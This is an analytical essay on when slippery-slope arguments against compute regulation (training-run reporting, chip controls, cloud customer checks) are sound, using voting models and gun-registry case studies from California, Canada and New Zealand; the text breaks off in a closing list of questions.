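# Slippery-slope arguments against compute regulation and when they are sound

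## The compute rules in dispute and the argument against them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. Governments have begun to regulate AI partly through compute, by asking developers to report very large training runs and restricting who may buy the most advanced chips. Some policy researchers also want cloud companies to check who rents their machines. Some critics object less to these rules than to what may follow them. They make a slippery-slope argument that a narrow rule now makes a broad and harmful rule more likely later. People often dismiss such arguments as fallacies, but early steps do sometimes make later ones more likely, and it is hard to tell which ones will.

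### Compute and its measures

Mechanically, an AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's output fits the data, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. This arithmetic is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total FLOP that all its chips perform, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

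Laws about models usually apply above a compute threshold, measured in total FLOP. One common threshold is 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it, and real clusters would take longer because they run below full speed.

The US export rules measure the chip itself by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Speed on shorter, less precise numbers counts for less. If the chips in the example above reach their speed on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

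Estimates of training compute usually count only the final run of pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large general dataset. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A legislature could therefore widen a rule without changing its threshold, by counting more activities toward the total. Inference, the running of a finished model, takes far less compute per request than training does, but all the requests to a popular service can together take several orders of magnitude more. The distinction between training and inference matters for the slippery-slope argument because a rule on large training runs affects a few developers, while a rule on inference affects the machines that handle ordinary people's questions and documents.

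Regulators like compute because it is easier to get hold of than the other ingredients of AI. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give four reasons:

- It is detectable: training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable: a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to keep from anyone.
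- It is quantifiable: officials can count chips and measure what they do.
- It comes from few suppliers: a handful of companies, sometimes only one, dominate each of several steps in design and manufacture.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that developers can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, and that a threshold can spare small companies, universities and individual researchers because training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars.

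Defenders of compute rules rely heavily on that last point. The other properties, though, are useful for any purpose. A government that can find ten thousand chips and withhold them for safety can also withhold them for worse reasons. Heim and colleagues, who favour compute rules, acknowledge that such measures can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that "some things are better ungoverned".

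### Three families of rule

Compute reporting rules require developers of very large models, and in some versions operators of large computing clusters, to report them to a government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than anyone had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues counted only three or four systems above that threshold as of March 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

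Chip controls require makers and sellers of advanced AI chips to keep them from certain buyers, and stronger versions also require them to check where the chips are. The United States restricts sales to China and has attached conditions to the sales it allows. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes such conditions in US rules from January 2026, which require chipmakers to identify their customers, much as banks do, and to vouch for physical security at their customers' customers.

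Cloud oversight requires companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and, in some versions, to report or refuse some of them. Establishing who a customer is and who owns it is called a know-your-customer check. Heim and colleagues would apply these checks only to direct purchasers of large amounts of AI computing.

Critics can find the wider rules they fear within a few paragraphs of the modest proposals in the essay by Heim and colleagues. The essay moves from customer checks to chips that can connect at high speed to only a few others, and then to a "start switch", held jointly by several parties, for risky training runs. Heim and colleagues call the switch speculative and attach a list of safeguards to the whole programme.

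### What makes it a slippery-slope argument

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision A, which a person might find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about a decision B, which that person opposes. In one of his examples, A is gun registration and B is gun confiscation. The definition suits disputes over compute, where A is the first rule, such as a duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and B is a wider rule, such as a duty to obtain a licence before starting one.

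Volokh's definition covers any mechanism, gradual or sudden, by which A raises the probability of B, regardless of the number of steps. B does not have to be "more of" A. A threshold that falls year by year is the usual picture of a slippery slope, but a sudden change can also qualify. Suppose a reporting law stands unchanged for five years, and then an AI-assisted attack leads a legislature to impose licensing within a week. If the register of developers made the licensing bill easier to write and pass, the reporting law raised the probability of licensing and the case fits the definition. If the legislature would have passed the same bill without the register, it does not.

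The usual reply is that legislators should judge each proposal on its own merits, adopting A if it is sound and rejecting B when somebody proposes it. That would be enough if the same people made both decisions with the same opinions, but Volokh argues that they often do not. A person may be able to draw a principled line between reporting and licensing, but the outcome depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators draw it in the same place. Volokh still grants that a first step is often a risk worth taking, and societies do accept some searches and some limits on speech.

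### How critics put it

In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023) argues that legal limits on large AI models would lead to an authority with the power to monitor and stop what people compute on their own laptops and phones. He reasons that today's systems rely on large matrix multiplications, which any computer can perform. Researchers have repeatedly reached similar results by different methods, so a limit on one method would send them to another, and they might in future spread training across many ordinary machines. An effective rule would therefore have to cover computing wherever it happens. Togelius calls this "not so much a slippery slope as an abyss".

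Togelius makes a stronger claim than Volokh, that A cannot achieve its purpose without B and not just that A makes B more likely. But governments live with many rules that have gaps, so his argument still needs a reason to think that lawmakers would widen this one rather than tolerate its gaps or abandon it. He is also arguing most directly against a limit on a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Part of his objection does not apply to a FLOP threshold, which counts arithmetic operations regardless of the model's design. His point about ordinary machines still applies, and it directly contradicts the claim of Heim and colleagues that advanced training is too big to hide.

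In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Jai Vipra (2024) discusses a stronger kind of chip control. The first step, A, is to build controls into AI chips that would let a third party monitor their use and shut them down remotely. The feared outcome, B, is a state that monitors and switches off any computing it finds inconvenient. A could lead to B through "function creep", the extension of a law or technology beyond its intended purpose. Vipra's example is facial recognition, which police can introduce to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance.

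In this version, the step from A to B is short because it requires no new technology and hardly any new law. The ability to shut down a chip exists from the start, and only its purpose changes. One example from policing does not show how likely anyone is to take that step. Vipra also raises problems with A itself, which would remain even if B never followed. Temporary licences would let a chip's supplier decide how the buyer may use it, and the US government could determine who in the world may train advanced models.

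The objection returned in July 2026, after a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together and track each other's chips. Alexander, who worked on the plan, reports that several people called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", after the prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. In this version of the argument, A is the registration and inspection of chip factories, chip buyers and data centres, and B is a surveillance state. The slogans omit how A would lead to B, but some critics were more specific.

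Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to the plan's "network taps", devices for watching the data traffic in data centres, and to its provision for shutting down most training compute. In his argument, A is this machinery for verifying an agreement, and B is a government using it for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length and answers that the US government can already look into data centres if it wants to, so the taps would mainly let the public and other countries see what it sees. Volokh's test depends on how much A raises the probability of B, and if this answer is right, A raises it only a little.

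*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2026), came closest to Volokh's form. A is government access to the contents of most AI use, with a promise to some consumers that companies will keep no record of what they type. B is the same access without the promise. The plan has elaborate provisions to hold the two countries to the deal but, according to 1a3orn, almost none to hold them to the privacy promise, which is "completely detachable". On this argument, a later government would keep the access and drop the promise. One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that governments could start with the plan and switch to a more authoritarian version, and asked whether the rival plans were any safer.

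Other objections to the same plan use similar words but are not slippery-slope arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" and argued that its proposals already violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. Naam sees the harm largely in A, so his objection does not depend on predicting B, and showing that B is unlikely would not rebut it.

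### The wider rules that critics fear

Alexander, whose essay disputes how much freedom the plan would take away, asks critics to name specific downsides instead of using the phrase "surveillance state". The request is reasonable because the phrase covers at least three different broader rules, and evidence for one of them has little bearing on the others.

*Licences for personal hardware.* The state would require permission to own or use a powerful home computer, or would limit what such a machine can do. The relevant evidence is mostly technical and concerns whether ordinary chips can do the work that the first rule is meant to control, and whether that is changing. Alexander notes that an H100, a leading AI chip, costs about $40,000, so a cheaper laptop or phone does not contain one. That is true of hardware in 2026, but a forecast also has to cover what cheaper chips will be able to do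 later, and whether lawmakers would then raise the threshold or regulate the chips in people's homes.

Compute rules could lead to surveillance of ordinary users without requiring a licence for a laptop, since people increasingly use AI on somebody else's machines. The risk depends on what information a rule makes available, and to whom. According to Heim and colleagues, a data-centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through, without reading what the customer computes. They expect customer checks on large direct purchasers to put almost no privacy burden on consumers. 1a3orn is worried about a different kind of access, to the text of people's requests. Anyone who predicts a move from customer records to private conversations has to explain where the new access would come from. If a rule already exposes the conversations,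 they only have to explain why the safeguards would fail.

*Political control over who may compute.* A government could refuse chips or cloud services to a company, a university or a foreign country because it dislikes them, or favour a firm with good connections. It could do this without reading private messages or registering home computers, because the largest AI projects depend on a few suppliers. Vipra fears this from the US government in particular, and Heim and colleagues warn of companies capturing their regulators and of officials seeking power or bribes. The relevant evidence is the grounds on which officials may refuse access, whether those refused can go to court, and how officials have used similar powers before.

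## Stating the argument so that it can be checked

Naming the feared rule supplies only one part of a slippery-slope argument. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), Rizzo and Whitman list three: a first decision that seems acceptable (A), a later decision that is clearly unacceptable (B), and a mechanism by which making A raises the likelihood of B.

A claim about legislation needs three more parts before anyone can test it. First, the critic has to say who would enact B, since they may not be the people who decide on A. An agency that can lower a reporting threshold by amending its own regulation faces fewer obstacles than a legislature that has to pass a licensing statute, so a prediction about one does not carry over to the other. Second, the critic has to give a time span, because a forecast without a date can never be proven wrong. Third, the critic has to say how likely B would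 be without A.

### The logical and the causal version

People use the phrase "slippery slope" for two different claims. In the logical version, no principled line separates A from B, so anyone who accepts A must accept B to be consistent. In the causal version, a line may well exist, but people will not keep to it. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature, notes that the logical version is not a prediction and can also be used to argue for accepting B. For example, some writers argue that because society already accepts better teaching and smaller classes as ways to improve thinking, it should also accept methods that act directly on the brain.

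Showing that A differs from B answers only the logical version of the argument. A reporting duty gives officials information and leaves the developer free to train, while a licensing rule lets officials stop the run, but later voters and officials may still disregard that difference. Whitman and Rizzo, in *Paternalist Slopes* (2007), follow the philosopher Bernard Williams in separating reasonable distinctions, which somebody can support with a sensible argument, from effective ones, which people can defend in practice. Some reasonable distinctions are not effective, and some effective ones are arbitrary.

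Compute thresholds are open to a form of the logical version that philosophers call the sorites, after the Greek word for "heap". If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then by repetition a single grain is a heap. Applied to compute, the argument is that no line is defensible because nobody can explain why a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a report and a run just below it does not. This inference is invalid. *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives the example of a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. A limit of 28 or 32 might save as many lives, but the exact number hardly matters so long as it is in the right range.

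People can still act on bad logic. Rizzo and Whitman imagine cases on a scale from 1, the clearest case for acting, to 0, the clearest case against. Officials treat two cases as alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. They act on a case at 0.95, then on one at 0.90 because it looks similar, then on one at 0.85, and eventually on one at 0.10, which nobody would have considered similar to the case at 0.95.

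Some experimental evidence supports this kind of drift. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford asked people whether a region had enough animal species to deserve protected status. When told that a region with a similar number had received the status, many who had said no changed their answer. *Slippery Slope Arguments* cautions that moral questions rarely involve numbers, but the experiment is more relevant to compute thresholds because they are numerical. Its participants, however, faced no pressure from constituents or lobbyists.

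If a critic argues that A will lead to B because the two are similar, whatever makes B bad may already be present in A. This is more likely the more alike they are, and when it is true, the critic should object to A itself.

### When the form is a fallacy

Logic textbooks usually list slippery-slope arguments among the fallacies, though some concede exceptions. The sorites inference is a fallacy, and so is claiming that a later outcome must follow when the critic has shown only that it might. Most bad examples are simply missing parts. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, calls these arguments "compressed". When Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, opponents called it the first step to "designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton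 does not think the opponents' fear was inherently unreasonable, but they had named only the first step and the final outcome. Until they explained how one would lead to the other, the reply was good enough.

In an earlier book, Walton (1992) argued that a well-made slippery-slope argument can shift the burden of proof to the other side. Van der Burg (1993) wrote in a review, *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, that even incorrect uses are "only seldom a fallacy".

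Walton's model of a reasonable slippery-slope argument is a father's warning to his daughter against trying heroin. She can stop at first, but tolerance and withdrawal make stopping harder, and she cannot know in advance when she will lose control. Walton makes this loss of control part of his definition, which is too strict for legislation because governments can repeal what they enact, as President Trump did with the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110. Volokh's looser test, a material rise in the probability of B, covers political cases that Walton's would exclude. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects instead that Walton's account fails to separate slippery slopes from other arguments about bad consequences.

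Some philosophers would rather not use slippery-slope arguments. Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, grants that some are cogent but thinks it prudent to avoid them in political debate, because people mainly use them to defend the status quo by making change frightening. David Enoch, in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, argues that they rest on the assumption that people are bad at keeping to distinctions. If that is true, people will also be bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and should not use them at all. Both objections have force against slogans, but less against a critic who states all six parts, because readers can then check the argument without relying on how alarming B sounds.

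### The baseline in which slopes do not occur

Volokh starts from a simplified world in which slippery slopes are unlikely. Its voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and have single-peaked preferences. A voter's preferences over an ordered set of options are single-peaked if the voter has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it. If the options run from no rule to reporting to licensing, someone who wants no rule prefers reporting to licensing, and someone who wants licensing prefers reporting to no rule.

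Suppose 30% of voters want no rule, 40% want reporting and 30% want licensing. The supporters of reporting and licensing together pass a reporting law with 70% of the vote. If someone then proposes licensing, the supporters of reporting vote with the opponents of all rules and defeat it, also with 70%. As long as opinions stay fixed, the people in the middle can have reporting (A) without risking licensing (B).

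Rizzo and Whitman show how this protection can fail, with an invented electorate voting on welfare and immigration:

- 49% want generous welfare, but would rather keep things as they are than have generous welfare with tighter immigration rules.
- 49% want to keep things as they are, but if generous welfare comes, they want tighter immigration rules with it.
- 2% want both changes, and would take generous welfare alone over no change.

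Generous welfare passes with 51%. Tighter immigration rules then pass with a different 51%, and the country ends up with a combination that 98% liked less than the original position. Voters could go back, but reversing a policy is often difficult. This happens because the second group has preferences with two peaks, meaning that they like both ends of the range better than the middle.

Each slippery-slope mechanism violates at least one assumption of the baseline. Preferences may have two peaks because A has lowered the cost of B, or because voters would rather have a strict rule than one that people evade. Adopting A may change opinions that the baseline treats as fixed, and busy people may ignore a small change that they would have resisted if they'd had time to consider where it led. Volokh considers the baseline a sensible first approximation in many cases, so a critic who predicts a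 slide from A to B should be able to say which assumption fails.

### The arithmetic of long chains

When a prediction has several steps, their probabilities multiply. If each of four steps has a 50% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Because each probability has to be conditional on the step before, the figure for licensing should be its chance in a country that already has reporting, which may differ from its chance today.

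Treating the steps as independent can make the estimated probability of the whole chain too low. Suppose half of all legislatures are eager to regulate computing and take each of four steps with 90% probability, while the other half are reluctant and take each with 10%. An observer who does not know which kind he faces will put each step at 50% and the whole chain at 6%. The correct figure is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33%, because a legislature that takes the first step is probably an eager one. But this does not show that A, the narrow measure, makes B, the wider one, more likely. An eager legislature might have reached B without A, and A may only have shown that it was eager. A can also change the odds, as in one of Volokh's hypothetical electorates, where 42% of voters support B before A is law and 60% support it afterwards.

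Assuming independence can also make the total too high, since, as Volokh notes, A sometimes makes B less likely. If developers' reports reassure officials that large training runs are few and well managed, the demand for licences may fade. Suppose the first step has a 50% chance, but each step taken reduces the pressure for the next, so the three later steps have only a 20% chance each. The chance of all four steps happening is then 0.4%.

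A low probability for one chain of steps does not show that B is unlikely, because other chains could also lead to B. Volokh lists six ways gun registration could lead to confiscation, though he finds only two fairly plausible.

### A worked example

One slippery-slope argument claims that reporting training runs will end in licences for home graphics cards, the components that draw video-game images and can also run AI models. A checkable version might be that if Congress requires developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (A), then within ten years it will require a licence to own a consumer graphics card above a certain speed (B). In this version, A leads to B because developers avoid reporting by spreading training across ordinary machines, a possibility that Togelius raised, and lawmakers then extend the rule to those machines.

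| Step after A | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty reaches smaller runs | Congress lowers the threshold or counts more activities toward it | Congress raises the threshold as chips improve, or repeals the duty |
| Developers move reportable runs to home machines | Investigators find such a run spread across thousands of consumer cards | Large runs stay in data centres, and developers file their reports |
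| Congress makes shops record who buys fast cards | The bill's sponsors cite unreported runs on home machines | Officials tolerate the evasion or fine the developers |
| Congress requires a licence to own a card | Sponsors argue that sales records alone have failed | The records exist for years and no licensing bill gets a vote |

Stated this way, the claim has visible weaknesses. If 100,000 cards each performed 10¹⁴ operations a second continuously, they would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Evasion on that scale is hard to imagine unless Congress first lowers the threshold or home machines become much faster. The register would also be less useful for the wider rule than a gun register is. Police can use a gun register to identify homes to search, but a register of training runs lists developers, so Congress would have to build a list of card owners from nothing.

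The critic still has to estimate the chance of B without A. An attack planned with AI on a home computer could lead Congress to license graphics cards even if no developer had ever filed a report. If the critic puts B at 6% with the reporting law and 4% without it, the law adds two percentage points, and only that increase should count when weighing the law's expected harms and benefits.

The prediction would be easier to defend if B were only the duty on shops to record buyers. The chain would be one step shorter and so more probable, though the harm would also be smaller.

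### Three common errors

Critics often cite a rule that was later widened and assume that the original rule caused the widening. Gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, but says we can't be sure it helped cause it. Growing hostility to guns could have produced both. Defenders of a first rule can make the opposite mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a later blog version of the article, warns that once B is law, people easily assume that powerful social forces had made it inevitable, when A may have changed the law's course. It helps to find out whether the people who enacted B used records, staff or legal powers that A had created.

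Another error is choosing only cases in which a rule widened. Ten such cases prove little until somebody counts the similar rules that stayed the same or shrank. Even a full count may miss some of the most dangerous first steps because, as Rizzo and Whitman note, people who believe a slippery-slope warning may never adopt A. One country's restraint also doesn't refute a prediction about another if the two differ in ways that matter to the mechanism.

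A critic who leaves B undefined can hardly be proved wrong, since almost any later rule about computers will seem to confirm a warning about a "surveillance state". Leaving B undefined also makes it easy to overlook the question of whether the widening would be bad. *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports the philosopher Thomas Douglas's argument that if later generations come to think B permissible, this is some evidence that it is. His argument has little force if B comes from officials or voters who wanted it all along. But if a critic defines B as, for example, a penalty for owning an unlicensed graphics card, the critic has to explain what would be wrong with it, and readers can decide whether they agree.

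## Checking whether the first rule makes a wider one cheaper

A first rule can make a wider one more likely by making it cheaper to adopt or enforce, even if nobody changes their opinion of either rule's merits. In this cost-lowering slope, people who liked the wider rule in principle but thought it would cost too much come to favour it because the first rule has covered part of the cost. This is easier to check than a claim about public opinion, because much of it depends on facts an outsider can look up, such as who holds a list and what is on it.

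### From gun registration to confiscation

Volokh's example is gun registration (A) and gun confiscation (B) in the United States. Without a register, police enforcing a ban would have to search every home, rely on informers, or accept that many owners would keep their guns. Searching every home would be very expensive, and it would reduce political support for the ban by angering people who own no guns and might otherwise favour it. With a register, police could search only the homes of registered owners who had failed to hand in their guns, which would cost less money and lose less support.

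A register could also change what police may lawfully do. The Fourth Amendment forbids a general search of all homes. Police normally need a warrant to search a particular home, and a magistrate will issue one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to think the search will find what the police are looking for. Volokh thinks a magistrate might accept an entry in the register as probable cause.

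Volokh finds two of the routes, lower cost and the power to search, fairly plausible. The other four are that people come to see gun ownership as a privilege, that they ignore registration because it seems too small to worry about, that registration gives gun-control campaigners momentum, and that the bother of registering reduces the number of gun owners and so their voting power.

Volokh uses street cameras to show how lower costs can change a vote. Policy A installs cameras whose tapes the police soon reuse, and policy B adds face recognition and permanent storage. Suppose 60% of voters like B in principle, but three in ten of them think cameras cost too much, so only 42% would vote for it and it would fail. Another 20% want A but not B, and three in ten of them also object to the cost, leaving 14%. Together, the remaining supporters pass A with 56%. Once the city has bought the cameras,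 the objection to their cost disappears and B passes with 60%. The example assumes that B costs nothing extra after A. In practice, storage and face recognition would cost something, so support would rise by less.

California has used gun records to seize guns since 2006. The state created one of its databases in 1980 to identify lost or stolen guns. Officials now compare such records with convictions, restraining orders and mental health reports to find people who acquired guns legally and later lost the right to keep them. The California Department of Justice's *Armed and Prohibited Persons System Report 2024* counts about 3.6 million recorded owners, of whom 25,911 were on the list of illegally armed people at the start of 2025. In several cases the report describes, agents found records of guns in a person's name, obtained a search warrant and seized the guns.

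These cases resemble Volokh's legal route, although the warrants may also have been based on other evidence. One man, for example, had brought a handgun to a hospital and threatened the staff. The programme is far from general confiscation, since it targets fewer than 1% of recorded owners. But legislators have added to the offences that disqualify a person from owning a gun, and each addition puts more names on the list. The records make those additions easier to enforce, whether or not the records influenced the legislators.

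### What a first rule leaves behind

A critic who says that A would "build the infrastructure" for B may be right about some parts of it and wrong about others. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power A would give the government. Compute rules may also leave behind contracts, because private companies would do much of the work. For each part, the test is whether B could use it as it stands or someone would first have to pay to change it.

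Data collected under an earlier rule can make a wider one easier to enforce. In May 2020 Canada banned more than 1,500 makes and models of gun. According to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025), about 110,000 of the affected guns belonged to a class that owners had to register, so officials knew who owned them and where they were. Owners had never had to register the rest, so the register couldn't help officials find them. The government estimated that there were 40,000 of these, based on 2012 records plus 25% for market growth, while the industry's estimate was about ten times as high.

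Who holds the data also matters. Public Safety Canada's *Strengthening Canada's Gun Laws* compares the country's former long-gun registry with the record-keeping rules that came later. The government held the registry, and police could consult it through their own computer system. Under the later rules, businesses keep the records, and police need reasonable grounds and often a judge's authorisation to see them. A wider rule that depended on these records would therefore be slower and more expensive to enforce than one that depended on the registry. The same distinction applies to the customer records that data centres hold.

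Deleting data is a weaker safeguard than never collecting it. Canada's Parliament ordered the long-gun records destroyed in 2012. The Western Standard reports that a government witness later agreed, under a senator's questioning, that officials had used "leftover data" from that year to estimate how many guns the ban would affect. But counting guns is very different from finding their owners, and Public Safety Canada describes the source as open-source records.

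Equipment installed under the first rule can make a wider rule cheaper even if it gives the government no new information at the start. In the camera example, Volokh's remedy is to buy cameras that do not work with face-recognition technology, so that a wider rule would require buying new ones. A chip that can only count its own operations would be of little use for shutting down a customer, whereas the remotely controlled chips that Vipra discusses could be used for that from the day they were installed. For software, such as Nvidia's for tracking its chips, present limits do not make a wider rule much more expensive if the manufacturer can install new functions remotely.

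A state with a large register still needs trained staff to act on it. California's gun-recovery programme had between 34 and 42 special agents in 2024, besides their supervisors, and analysts had to check names by hand across mostly unconnected databases. The state's Department of Justice investigated 8,501 people that year and recovered 1,520 guns. At that rate, it would need more than 400 years to investigate every recorded owner. In 2025, according to the California Department of Justice (2026), agents made 26,000 contacts with individuals and recovered 1,437 guns, about 18 contacts per gun.

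Staff do gain experience, which can make B look less risky. Volokh notes that voters who have watched a government run a modest programme and correct its early mistakes may trust it with a larger one. Officials who had spent five years reading reports on training runs would know the industry well, and a licensing office would want to hire them, but they would have no practice in deciding applications or defending a refusal in court.

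**Legal authority.** Canada's cabinet imposed the 2020 ban without a new act of Parliament, through an Order in Council that amended existing regulations. A compute-reporting statute could similarly allow wider rules without new legislation if it let an agency lower the threshold, demand new kinds of information or forbid a training run. If the agency may only receive reports, supporters of licensing have to win another vote in the legislature.

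How much protection that vote gives depends on the circumstances. In New Zealand, a ban on certain rapid-firing guns required a new act. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's overview*, Parliament passed the act on 11 April 2019, 27 days after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March.

Suppose a know-your-customer rule leads cloud companies to rewrite their terms so that every customer agrees to prove its identity, let the company pass its records to the government, and accept suspension on request. If a wider rule later requires the companies to refuse certain customers, they already have the contractual right to do so. Terms that allowed disclosure only for the original identity check would be less useful for the wider rule. A legislature can often override private contracts, so existing terms would mostly save the wider rule's supporters time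 and lawsuits.

### When a weak rule creates demand for a strict one

A first rule can also lead to a wider one by working badly. In an enforcement-need slope, some voters who would have preferred no rule come to prefer the wider rule (B) to a first rule (A) that others openly evade. These voters could supply the step missing from Togelius's argument about home machines.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* gives the example of William Howard Taft, a former US president who opposed Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce. After it became law, he upheld harsh enforcement methods as chief justice, including warrantless wiretaps and prosecutions of the same crime by both state and federal authorities.

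A hypothetical electorate shows how a minority with Taft's attitude can decide the outcome. The voters choose among no rule (0), an easily evaded duty to report large training runs (A), and licences and inspections (B).

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst | A reason for ranking them this way |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0, A, B | Every rule is a burden, and a stricter one is a heavier burden |
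| 20% | A, 0, B | Reports are useful, but licences give the state too much power |
| 20% | 0, B, A | No rule is best, but an evaded rule punishes honest developers |
| 35% | B, A, 0 | Large training runs need as much control as possible |

A beats no rule by 55 to 45, with votes from the 20% who like it best and the 35% who want strict control. Developers then evade it, and somebody proposes B. A different 20%, who most dislike an evaded rule, join the 35%, and B beats A by 55 to 45. At the beginning, B would have lost to no rule by 35 to 65. Nobody's ranking has changed, yet the moderates who liked A best end with the outcome they like least.

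The voters who switch to B would rather repeal A than tighten it. But repeal fails by 45% to 55% as long as the moderates prefer a reporting duty, even one that is evaded, to no duty at all. If the moderates expect B to follow, they can vote for repeal, which would then pass with 65%.

The example also works only if something keeps B in place, because 65% of these voters would still rather have no rule. A president who favoured B could veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house of Congress, slightly more than 65%. Some opponents of B may also stop opposing it once the government has paid for the inspectors. Without some such obstacle, the voters would repeal B, and A could then win again. Volokh's own version, which concerns a marijuana ban, requires 55% for any change in the law, so repeal of the strict ban fails with only 50%.

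This kind of slope requires some voters who think the rule slightly unwise but an unenforced rule very unwise, because people who think the rule a serious mistake will be glad that others evade it. The evasion must also be widespread and visible, and the voters must believe that B would stop it, since otherwise they would see B as a bigger failure. Enough of them must also switch. B starts with 35% in the example, so it needs more than 15 of the 20 points that switch. If A worked and those voters ranked it above B, B would lose by 35 to 65.

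A smaller group can be decisive if B is already close to passing. In another of Volokh's examples, B has 54% support and needs 55%, so a group of 2% is enough. But in that case A adds little, and some other event could easily have supplied the missing votes.

The Volokh Conspiracy lists several reasons why people may favour enforcement once a law exists. They resent those who break it and get away with it, and political leaders do not like to admit that a law has failed. A ban can also drive out the most law-abiding people, such as marijuana dealers who quit when the drug becomes illegal, and voters have less sympathy for those who remain. A reporting duty might have a similar effect, since well-known developers would file their reports and those who did not would seem to be hiding something. These tendencies are plausible, but they do not show how many voters would rank B above an evaded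 A. A pollster could find out by asking people to rank the three options, with A described as a rule that many developers evade.

### Where these mechanisms fail

The cost-lowering slope fails when officials cannot use A's infrastructure to find the people or machines that B would target. A register of developers, for example, would not help them find people who need a licence for a home graphics card. An incomplete list can still be useful if the unlisted targets are near the listed ones. California's records omit most rifles and shotguns acquired before 2014, as well as guns acquired illegally. Of the 1,520 guns that agents recovered in 2024, 639 had no recorded link to the person who had them. The records led agents to somebody with a recorded gun, and they found others in the same place. Similarly, a register of developers might lead officials to smaller runs by the same companies, but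 probably not to runs by people unconnected to them.

Removing a difficulty also has no effect on whether B passes if that difficulty was never the obstacle. When New Zealand passed its ban, neither the police nor any other agency knew how many of the prohibited guns existed, according to Newstalk ZB's *Auditor General report shows gun buyback admin costs nearly double estimate*. Owners had nevertheless handed in 61,332 guns or had them modified to comply by February 2020. A register might have helped police collect more, but Parliament passed the ban without one, and Canada also banned guns that it could not count.

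Making a wider rule cheaper to enforce may not make it more likely to pass. Volokh notes that in some places voters would reject a handgun ban even if it were cheap and lawful to enforce. Similarly, if legislators reject compute licences because they fear losing an industry to another country, a register of developers would not remove that fear.

Infrastructure can affect how well B works even where it did not help B pass. Canada set aside money to compensate individual owners for an estimated 136,000 guns, and Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026) reported resistance to the programme from several provinces, including Alberta and Ontario. Owners had declared just over 68,000 guns by the end of the declaration period, about half the estimate, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026).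 Comparing the response for registered and unregistered guns would help show how much difference the register made.

A narrow rule that works can reduce the demand for a wider one. In Volokh's marijuana example, 10% of voters prefer a mild ban and would accept a strict ban only if the alternative were no ban. Once the mild ban exists, they oppose the strict one. Another 20% begin to support the strict ban because they cannot tolerate an unenforced law, so its support rises from 50% to 60%. If the first group were 20% of voters and the second 10%, the mild ban would instead cut support for the strict one from 60% to 50%. If any change needed 55% support, the mild ban would then have prevented a strict ban that could otherwise have passed.

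Better enforcement of A weakens the enforcement-need slope, because fewer people evade the rule and fewer voters lose patience with it. But enforcement takes inspectors, records and equipment, which B might later use. A's designer can reduce this problem by choosing tools that serve A but are of little use for B, as with the incompatible cameras. Volokh also suggests legal limits that make B harder to adopt, such as a constitutional right. If the moderates trust those limits, they can vote for A with less fear that it will lead to B.

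### Questions to put to a rule

A reader can test a particular first rule by naming the wider rule that critics fear and asking:

- What would officials have to find in order to enforce B, and would A's records show it?
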